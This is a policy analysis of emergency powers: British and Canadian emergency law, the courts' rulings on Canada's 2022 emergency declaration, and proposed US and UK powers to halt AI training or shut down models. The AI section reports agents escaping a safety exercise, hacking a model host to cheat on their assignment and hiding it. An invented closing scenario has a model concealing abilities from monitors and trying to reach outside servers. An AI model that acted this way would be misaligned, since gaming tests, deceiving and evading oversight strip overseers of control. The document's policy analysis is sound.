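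Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act would have been much more practical as a temporary measure. A committee of MPs was not convinced that the Act had been unusable, and saw a possible role for it as a "stop-gap". Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four sitting days. Emergency regulations under Part 2 could have covered the most urgent needs for 30 days while members examined the bill properly. The official COVID-19 inquiry has since recommended that the government consider using Part 2 in this way.

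Governments also left the 1920 Act unused for thirty years after 1974, before the new conditions existed. The triple lock therefore cannot be the whole reason ministers have not used Part 2, and relaxing it might not lead them to use the power more often. The growth of laws for particular sectors is probably at least as important.

The better remedy is to put similar safeguards in the laws that ministers use. Both parliamentary committees recommended this for future pandemic or emergency legislation. It would remove much of the incentive to avoid Part 2 and protect the public whichever law a minister chose.

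In its 2026 call for views, which closed on October 4, the Cabinet Office asked again whether the triple lock was still appropriate. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks, which means by late December.

### The War Book and the Defence Readiness Bill

Part 2 has more serious limits in a major war. Mason points out that ministers could not use it to introduce conscription, stop strikes or impose long prison sentences. Parliament would have to pass other laws for that, as it did in 1939. The government also no longer has a War Book to guide the transition to war.

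The War Book began before the First World War as a single volume setting out what each department would do and in what order. Later versions covered the requisition of ships, censorship, and the dispersal of the government. Forces News' *The UK's plan in the event of a war* also lists the evacuation of hospitals and the closure of schools. The practice declined after the Cold War, and Mason says it was abandoned in 2004, the year of the Civil Contingencies Act.

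The government is now reviving the War Books. On April 10, 2026, the head of the armed forces, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed that work on a new version was under way (Haynes, 2026, *UK working on major plan to prepare country for war*). In July ministers sped up the programme and promised to finish the rewrite by the end of the year, a deadline they repeated in September (Allison, 2026, *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year*). They plan to test the result in a 2027 exercise. Sky News' *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* (2026) describes it as the largest home defence exercise for several decades. It would address the problem Wells identified by letting officials practise with the plans before they need them.

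A War Book gives nobody legal authority, so a plan to requisition a port still needs a law that permits it. In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review recommended a Defence Readiness Bill that would give ministers "powers in reserve" to use as a crisis escalated towards war. These powers would help the government mobilise industry and military reserves and gain access to private infrastructure. For example, the armed forces could use commercial facilities if Brize Norton, the Royal Air Force's largest station, became unavailable. The bill would also require annual public reports on the country's readiness for war.

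The House of Lords Library (2026) describes slow progress on the bill. The day after the review came out, the government said it would introduce the bill around the start of 2026, but soon postponed it to a later session. The legislative programme announced in May 2026 omitted the bill, which Lord Robertson, who led the review, called a "major failing". In September ministers said they still intended to introduce it during the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Some measures are moving ahead separately. The UK Government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026), for instance, would enlarge the pool of reserves.

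The bill's scope is also unsettled. Lord Harris, who chairs the independent National Preparedness Commission, wants it to include pandemics, extreme weather and other civil emergencies. The government would need many of the same resources in those emergencies as in a war. But a wider bill could take longer to write, and it could make powers designed for a war available in much smaller crises. If Parliament widens the bill, the triggers and time limits for civil emergencies should be at least as strict as those in Part 2.

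Mason proposes drafting the main war powers in secret and then sorting them by the authority they would need. Ministers would rely on Part 2 where they could and put as many of the other powers as possible into the Defence Readiness Bill. The rest would go into a draft Emergency War Powers Bill, which Parliament could debate as a crisis approached. As a last resort, ministers would use the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining power to act without Parliament. Mason acknowledges that nobody has tested that power in such an emergency since the Human Rights Act.

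He accepts that the detailed plans must stay secret but wants a public debate about the principles. That would improve on the approach of the American planners of 1959, who held back their War Resources Act for Congress to pass after an attack. The weak point is the draft war powers bill. If members first saw it as war approached, they might have no more time to consider it than Parliament had in August 1939, so the government should publish the text as soon as it is ready.

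The Lords Constitution Committee has similarly recommended that ministers consult Parliament beforehand on all emergency bills drafted in advance, as they did on the draft of the 2004 Act. In their *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee’s report on COVID-19*, ministers promised only that they would "always endeavour" to provide opportunities for such scrutiny.

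## Canada's Emergencies Act and its use in 2022

Canada's nearest equivalent to Britain's emergency regulations, which Britain has never used, is the Emergencies Act of 1988. The federal government has used the Act once, declaring a public order emergency on February 14, 2022, to end protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The emergency lasted nine days. A public inquiry later concluded that the government had met the Act's threshold for declaring an emergency, but two courts have ruled that it had not.

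### The War Measures Act in October 1970

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act of 1914, which Canada had used in both world wars, including against Japanese Canadians. Cabinet could activate the old law by proclaiming a "real or apprehended" war, invasion or insurrection. The law did not define these terms. It also made the proclamation "conclusive evidence" of the emergency, so courts could not review the decision, as the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) explained in its judgment on the events of 2022.

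Canada used the War Measures Act in peacetime only once, in October 1970. The Front de libération du Québec, a violent separatist group, had kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister. Before dawn on October 16, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government proclaimed an apprehended insurrection. Its regulations outlawed the group and let police search and arrest people without a warrant. Police arrested nearly 500 people, including writers, singers and union activists, and released most of them without charge.

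### What Parliament put in its place

Parliament wrote the 1988 Act to prevent such abuses. The original bill would have let Cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. After committee hearings, the government changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds" and made similar changes in about 20 places. Perrin Beatty, the minister who sponsored the bill, told the committee that the new wording would let people take the government to court over a frivolous declaration.

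The Act covers four kinds of emergency, each with its own time limit and list of powers.

| Kind of emergency | What it covers | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disasters, disease, accidents and pollution | 90 days |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days |
| International | Coercion or serious violence that threatens Canada or its allies | 60 days |
| War | War or armed conflict, real or imminent, involving Canada or its allies | 120 days |

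To declare a public order emergency, Cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to the security of Canada exists and is serious enough to be a national emergency. The Act uses the definition of a security threat in the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The part of that definition at issue in 2022 covers activities that aim at or support "acts of serious violence against persons or property" for political, religious or ideological ends.

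A national emergency is an urgent, temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceeds the capacity or authority of a province. A serious threat to the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity can also qualify, but the government did not rely on that ground in 2022. In either case, the situation must be one that no other federal law can deal with effectively.

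The government must consult the affected provinces. If the emergency affects only one province, Cabinet cannot declare it until that province says it cannot cope. Within seven sitting days of the declaration, ministers must give both Houses of Parliament written reasons and a motion to confirm it. Either House can end the emergency by rejecting the motion, and the government cannot veto that decision as an American president could. A declaration lasts up to 30 days, the same limit as in Britain, and Cabinet can extend it only if Parliament confirms the extension.

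A committee of members from both Houses reviews how ministers use the powers. The Act allows the government to keep an order out of the official gazette, but requires it to send the text to this committee within two days. The members swear an oath of secrecy and can revoke or amend the order. By contrast, no committee of Congress is known to have seen a PEAD.

The Act forbids detaining citizens or permanent residents on grounds such as race or religion, and emergency orders must comply with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. The government must pay reasonable compensation to people who suffer losses because of the measures, and they can appeal the amount to a Federal Court judge. Cabinet must open an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency, and the inquiry must report to Parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end.

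### The blockades

The protests began over a rule that, from January 15, 2022, required truck drivers entering Canada to be vaccinated against COVID-19. On January 28 a convoy of hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa with thousands of people, many of them peaceful. Trucks blocked the streets around Parliament and sounded their horns, and people reported harassment and assaults. The protesters said they would stay until governments dropped every pandemic rule. On February 2 the city's police chief warned that there might not be "a policing solution".

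Other protesters blocked border crossings, beginning with Coutts, Alberta, on January 29. On February 6 a blockade started at the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, Ontario, the busiest crossing in the country. A court issued an injunction against it on February 11, the day Ontario declared its own state of emergency, and police cleared the bridge on February 13.

On February 14 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, arrested eleven people at Coutts and seized 14 firearms, ammunition and body armour. Four of them faced charges of conspiracy to commit murder. The two blocked crossings in Ontario had reopened by the end of that day, but about 500 trucks and other vehicles were still in downtown Ottawa.

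### Nine days of emergency powers

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted the provincial premiers on the morning of February 14 and declared an emergency across Canada a few hours later. Most premiers had told him it was unnecessary. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported it.

Cabinet issued its orders the next day. The orders banned people from joining an assembly that might reasonably be expected to breach the peace by seriously disrupting traffic or trade, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. They also banned travel to such an assembly, with some exemptions, and giving money or supplies to the people there. Offenders faced up to five years in prison. Officials could require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles for reasonable payment.

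A separate economic order required banks, insurers and crowdfunding sites to freeze the assets of anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned activities, and to report what they found to the RCMP or CSIS. No warrant was needed. The RCMP gave banks information on about 57 people and organisations, and the banks froze about 257 accounts. A Finance Department official told a parliamentary committee on February 22 that the accounts frozen by then held about C$7.8 million.

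Between February 17 and 21, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. The Senate had not yet voted when the government revoked the declaration on February 23.

It is hard to tell how much the emergency powers helped. The protests lost momentum after banks began freezing accounts, and the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the orders were convenient and effective. But it also found that the Ottawa police mainly needed more officers, and the orders did not provide any. The Coutts crossing reopened on the day Cabinet issued the orders, after police made arrests under ordinary criminal law.

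### Was there a threat to the security of Canada?

Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry that the Act requires and reported on February 17, 2023. He concluded that the government had met the threshold for invoking the Act, although he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and thought reasonable people could disagree. He noted that the Act relies on "broad, open-ended concepts" such as "threat" and "serious".

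In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unlawful. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026.

The Federal Court of Appeal gave Cabinet less latitude than Rouleau did. It agreed that ministers have wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency, but only once the legal conditions exist. In the court's view, whether ministers have reasonable grounds to believe those conditions exist is an objective question, much like others that courts decide, and the open-ended wording of the conditions does not make it a matter of policy.

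Both courts held that serious violence against a person means at least bodily harm. The government had argued that it meant any violence beyond minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. Under the courts' definition, Coutts was the only clear case of threatened serious violence, and the police had already dealt with it. The government's other reports were mostly vague.

CSIS had also concluded that the protests were not a threat to national security under the definition. CSIS's conclusion did not bind Cabinet, but the appeal judges thought it should have carried substantial weight. Canada's top civil servant asked for another assessment on February 14, and Cabinet acted before anyone had written it. In her final memorandum to Trudeau, she advised that the unrest met the definition but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

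The government relied heavily on the economic damage from the border blockades to justify invoking the Act. Mosley thought the government's reasons would have been enough if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined. The Federal Court of Appeal warned that if blocking trade counted as serious violence against property, a government could use the Act against people who blocked a pipeline or a railway to advance a cause.

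The courts' reading of the text seems better, but it leaves a gap, because a long blockade could cause shortages of fuel or medicine without any violence. Rouleau recommended that Parliament remove the borrowed definition, and both courts said any change was up to Parliament.

### Was there a national emergency?

Mosley and the appeal judges agreed that there was no national emergency, but for somewhat different reasons. Mosley thought the Act required the federal government to wait while the provinces worked out whether they could cope. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, saying it would be "manifestly irresponsible" for Cabinet to wait indefinitely when people were in serious danger.

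Mosley accepted that the protest in Ottawa had exceeded Ontario's capacity to deal with it, but the appeal judges pointed out that the province could have sent provincial police and appointed officers from elsewhere in Canada, and that the RCMP could have enforced the criminal law in the city. They also found no evidence that the protest had endangered residents' lives, health or safety, however stressful it was.

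Secrecy may have hurt the government's case. Ministers had considered using the armed forces at a meeting on February 13, but the court received only redacted minutes. The government's lawyers argued that soldiers lacked the right training and equipment. The judges gave this argument no weight because Cabinet's reasons did not mention it.

### Charter rights

Both courts found that the ban on assemblies violated freedom of expression. A person who stood quietly on Parliament Hill with a placard could have gone to prison because other people were blocking the street, and so could anyone who brought that person food or water.

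The Federal Court of Appeal listed narrower options that Cabinet could have chosen: limiting the ban to Ontario and Alberta, exempting peaceful protesters, or banning only the act of creating a blockade. Nova Scotia and Ontario had already issued orders of this last type.

Cabinet issued its orders within a day of the declaration. If officials had drafted a model order on blockades in advance and published it for comment, someone would probably have noticed that it covered peaceful protesters.

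The courts also found a breach of the right against unreasonable search and seizure. Mosley treated freezing an account as a seizure and the banks' compulsory reports as searches. An RCMP superintendent had confirmed that the force needed only a "bare belief" to act. The Federal Court of Appeal's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), bases the breach on the searches and does not say whether the freezing was also unlawful. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), however, reports that the ruling covered both.

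| | Rouleau inquiry, 2023 | Federal Court, 2024 | Federal Court of Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds to believe in a security threat | Yes | No | No |
| Grounds to believe in a national emergency | Yes | No, although Ottawa's protest exceeded Ontario's capacity | No, and Ontario had more police it could have used |
| Freedom of expression | No binding ruling | Breached | Breached |
| Freedom of peaceful assembly | No binding ruling | Not breached | Not decided |
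| Search and seizure | No binding ruling | Breached by the freezing and the reports | Breached, at least by the searches |

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. It will also hear cross-appeals from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation, the two groups that brought the main challenges. The government has until February 1, 2027, to file its written argument, according to the court's docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Other filings can continue until May 10, and the court has not set a hearing date.

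The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley gave this argument some support when he wrote that he had at first leaned towards the government's side and might have agreed to invoke the Act if he had been in the room.

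But much of the evidence against the declaration already existed on February 14, including the CSIS assessment and the premiers' objections. The head of the RCMP had also emailed the public safety minister's chief of staff to say that the police had not exhausted their existing powers, but she never got to present that view to the ministers' crisis group. If Cabinet did not know her view, the fault lay with how the government passed on advice.

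The challengers do not want to abolish the Act. Howard Sapers, director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), called the powers "necessary in extreme circumstances" in CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026).

### Which checks worked in time

No court or legislature stopped or narrowed the orders while they were in force. The premiers objected before the declaration, but Cabinet's written reasons did not engage with their views, a failure that the Federal Court of Appeal called a serious deficiency. By the time the Commons voted, a week after the declaration, banks had frozen accounts and the police operation in Ottawa was almost over.

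The courts could not act in time either. Kristen Nagle, a nurse who had joined the protest, sued on February 17, and the civil liberties association sued the next day. On February 25, two days after the government had revoked the measures, a judge heard Nagle's request to suspend them.

The Act's deadlines may have shortened the emergency. The government gave up its emergency powers after nine days, with a Senate vote pending and an inquiry certain to follow. But the Ottawa streets were clear by then, which could explain the decision just as well.

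The duty to give written reasons proved more useful later, when judges assessed the government's decision against the reasons it had been required to publish within days.

The compulsory inquiry was probably the most effective check after the emergency. Rouleau questioned Trudeau and eight other ministers, and his inquiry revealed the CSIS assessment, the RCMP email and the memorandum to Trudeau. The two civil liberties groups then used this material in court, over the government's objections, and it helped the judges reach the opposite conclusion to Rouleau's.

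The government also argued that the lawsuits no longer mattered because the emergency had ended, but Mosley heard them. He held that courts could review a declaration even though the Act provides for a parliamentary committee and an inquiry, according to Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government’s powers* (2024).

The rulings against the government were unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when courts in the common-law world review emergency declarations. Lawfare likewise calls Canada "a notable exception" to a drift towards rule by emergency. But Mosley ruled 23 months after the emergency, and the appeal took two more years, so the rulings are more likely to restrain a future Cabinet than to have helped anyone in February 2022.

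People with frozen accounts needed a way to challenge the freeze within days, but the economic order gave them none. This was one of Mosley's main reasons for finding that the government had not justified the order.

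## Proposed powers to halt AI training or seize computing hardware

Canada's Cabinet issued its orders within a day of declaring an emergency in 2022. Some campaigners and legislators think an emergency involving advanced AI could require a faster response. If a model escaped its developer's control, or a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) turned out to be dangerous, a government might have only hours or days to act. They want a law in place beforehand that lets the government order a halt. Neither the United States nor Britain is known to have enacted such a power, but legislators in both countries proposed one in 2026.

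That summer more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This is probably the breakout from OpenAI's testing environment that Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) dates to mid-July.

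The order a government would need to give depends on the emergency. Stopping a training run means halting the chips in one data centre, or in several that work together. To stop a model already on sale, the developer has to cut off its users, who may include hospitals and banks. The hardest case is a model that has copied itself onto other companies' computers, because officials would first have to find the copies.

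### What existing American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence and require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the act as a collection of separate authorities, some narrow and others potentially broad, though many people think it lets the government take over an industry. The original act did let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

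A dangerous model could plausibly count as a matter of "national defense" under the Defense Production Act, because the statutory definition, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. But the act's main powers are for getting things made and delivered, not for halting work. The government might try ordering a data centre to devote all its chips to a defence contract, which would push out the training run, but it would need real defence work for the chips. Or the president might "allocate" none of the centre's capacity to training. That would use a power to share out resources as a power to ban an activity, and the judges who refused to find a tariff power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might well refuse to find a power to ban training in this act.

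The act has been more useful for getting information. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) describes how President Biden's executive order used the act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

IEEPA could probably stop a foreign customer from renting American chips, but it requires a foreign interest, so it fits poorly when an American company trains its own model in the United States. Section 706 of the Communications Act might let a president cut a data centre's outside connections during a war or a threat of one. That could help prevent a model from copying itself elsewhere, but training would continue on the chips inside the building.

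Lawfare considered all three statutes as a basis for making companies submit their models for vetting, and thought that IEEPA and the Communications Act could be "dismissed fairly easily". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a study for the Institute for Law & AI, was more favorable to IEEPA, listing it among the promising authorities along with the Defense Production Act, export rules, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. It rated section 706 less promising. But the study was about tracking and licensing advanced models in normal times, not stopping one at short notice. Even for tracking and licensing, the Institute concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

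### The export order of June 2026

Federal export controls led Anthropic, an AI developer, to take two of its models offline in 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

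Anthropic announced the shutdown the day the letter was dated, so the order worked as quickly as most advocates of a kill switch could want, but its legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence services. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department had no such power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

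Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In these respects, the order resembled a PEAD more than a public standby power.

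On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the original order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Lutnick lifted the remaining controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW.

The order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans. A similar order about an unfinished model might have barred foreign researchers from the project, but their American colleagues could have continued training it.

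The government can also get results by making a request, which takes effect quickly and leaves a court nothing to review. Mayer Brown notes that another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government asked it to.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) focuses more on how officials reached the June order than on whether it was wise. The government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for AI, and the company got no due process. That is a good argument for legislating in advance, even for people who think the models should have stayed online.

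### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An earlier dispute shows how the government could misuse such powers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The label, which the government had previously applied only to businesses tied to foreign adversaries, threatened to shut Anthropic's products out of all defence contracting.

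Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech and called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that she suspended the ruling for seven days to allow an appeal and that a related lawsuit was continuing in Washington.

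During the dispute, officials reportedly also explored using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply models for defence, according to *Defense Production Act for AI models explained*, a page by an AI vendor. The act is meant to secure supplies, so it would be much better suited to that use than to halting training.

None of these measures could have stopped a training run. A company that needs government contracts might pause one under pressure, but a company that refused would probably be within its legal rights. The president could claim an inherent power to shut down its data centre, as Truman claimed one to seize the steel mills, but would face much the same difficulty in court.

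### American proposals for a halt

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill from an advocacy group, combined permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe, who was the group's director, corrected a critic who had said the emergency powers would last six months, writing that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. An official below the president could therefore presumably start the emergency. Two months is a long time to leave that decision with one official, and it is twice as long as Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act or a Canadian public order emergency allows. Congress has not enacted the bill.

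Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a much narrower bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to develop. They would have to maintain the technical ability to shut the model down, stop it from answering and cut off particular users.

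The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate. An incident could be unintended conduct by a model that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. It could also be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that nobody intended. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that a mistaken shutdown could be reversed. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

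The company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and provides no compensation.

The bill has two large gaps. It covers only models that a company already offers to others, so it would not cover a new model still in training, although the secretary could perhaps change that by regulation. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a safety exercise. OpenAI could have argued that this was testing, and the government could have replied that testing ended once the agents broke into somebody else's computers.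 The bill should settle that question, because escapes are especially likely during tests of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's proposal would leave the decision to a court. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous models, with safeguards against overreach. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

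Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to petition a federal court to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but the wording still favours the developer. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

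Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most advanced AI systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would then supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

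The proposed pause is closer to an ordinary prohibition than to an emergency power, because no incident would be needed to trigger it. The definition of superintelligence is also very broad. The strongest models of late 2026 already match people on a wide range of tasks, so a regulator might conclude that some models already on sale meet it.

Other bills in Congress deal mainly with inspection. Under the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, licensed auditors would check developers' safety practices. Bullock, who studied an earlier draft, could not tell what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

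### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with him on the text, and eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it. Under the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), ministers could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it.

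The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines that risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The same "reasonable grounds" standard let Canadian judges review the 2022 declaration.

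The minister would have to give Parliament a report within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament would not have to approve the order. This is a weaker check than the one in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. The High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation, but the amendment expressly provides for this only when ministers have used their enforcement powers, for example by closing a building. A company that obeyed at once might therefore find it harder to get compensation than one that resisted.

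In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea that month and put forward its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. These powers would let the government investigate a model but not switch it off.

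| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident has occurred | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | None for the pause. The ban applies to any system that meets the definition | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
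| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Congress, then a new agency | A minister |
| Duration | No end date | None reported | The ban is permanent. The pause lasts until rules exist | No end date |
| Review | Petition to the secretary, then an appeals court | The judge decides before anything stops | None in the sponsors' summary | Report to Parliament. High Court in enforcement cases |
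| Compensation | None | None reported | None in the sponsors' summary | Possible in enforcement cases |
| Status | Introduced July 2026, not enacted | Under revision, never introduced | Announced September 2026, not enacted | Opposed by the government |

### What a halt needs in practice

Officials can't enforce an order to stop a training run if they don't know where the run is, so they need a register of large computing clusters that lists each cluster's owner, location and main customers. The register would have to include customers because a cloud company may rent thousands of chips to a developer without knowing what the developer is training.

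Britain has taken a first step towards a register of data centres. Clause 13 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires data centre operators to give regulators their names, addresses and other details, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). In the United States, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (US Congress, 2024), which Congress did not pass, defined a "covered data center" by its maximum computing capacity. That would be a sensible way to decide which data centres must register.

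The government also needs the name and phone number of someone at each site who can stop the chips at any hour, and of a deputy. Sobel's amendment would require secure communication channels for this. Ordinary email might be unsafe if the model had broken into the company's network, and operators would need a way to verify shutdown orders received by phone, because hackers could impersonate a minister to shut down a data centre.

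The amendment would also require companies to hold regular exercises, and would require a review before a data centre could reopen. The Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version. In June, an order about foreigners showed why such measures matter. It shut out all of Anthropic's users because the company had no quick way to block only some of them.

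Training runs are easier to stop than AI services already in use. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so a company that stops in an orderly way loses little more than the time its chips sit idle. Stopping a widely used model could interrupt medical or financial work, so the people giving the order should know beforehand which customers need a backup.

Officials must then check that training has stopped. The Kill Switch Act provides for audits and inspections, but inspectors who have never seen a large cluster will struggle to tell a stopped run from one that has moved elsewhere. Bullock argues that the government can't build this expertise in days or even months, so it has to start early.

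Reporting is probably the weakest part of the current proposals. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk. If the danger develops within hours, the government might not hear about it in time under either deadline.

### An invented scenario

The following scenario is invented, and its times are guesses. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer at an American company discovers that a half-trained model has been hiding some of its abilities from the monitoring software and has tried to reach outside servers. Executives think the behavior is a software fault and decide to keep training over the weekend. The engineer tells an outside evaluator, who alerts the government at 8 p.m.

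Suppose first that Congress has passed the Kill Switch Act and extended it to models in training. The secretary of homeland security calls the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and signs an order at 11 p.m. The company has practised shutting down, so the chips stop by midnight. It has until 11 p.m. on Sunday to ask the secretary to reconsider and may wait until the following Friday for an answer, while a court could take weeks.

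Now suppose Congress has passed Anthropic's draft instead, with the same extension. Commerce Department lawyers work overnight and file a petition at noon on Saturday. A judge hears both sides on Sunday and must decide whether the model's failed attempt to reach other servers shows an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. If she finds that it does, the run stops on Sunday evening. She could easily refuse, because nobody knows yet what the model was trying to do.

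| | Executive order | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to halt | About 6 hours | About 2 days |
| First independent check | After the halt, perhaps weeks later | Before the halt |
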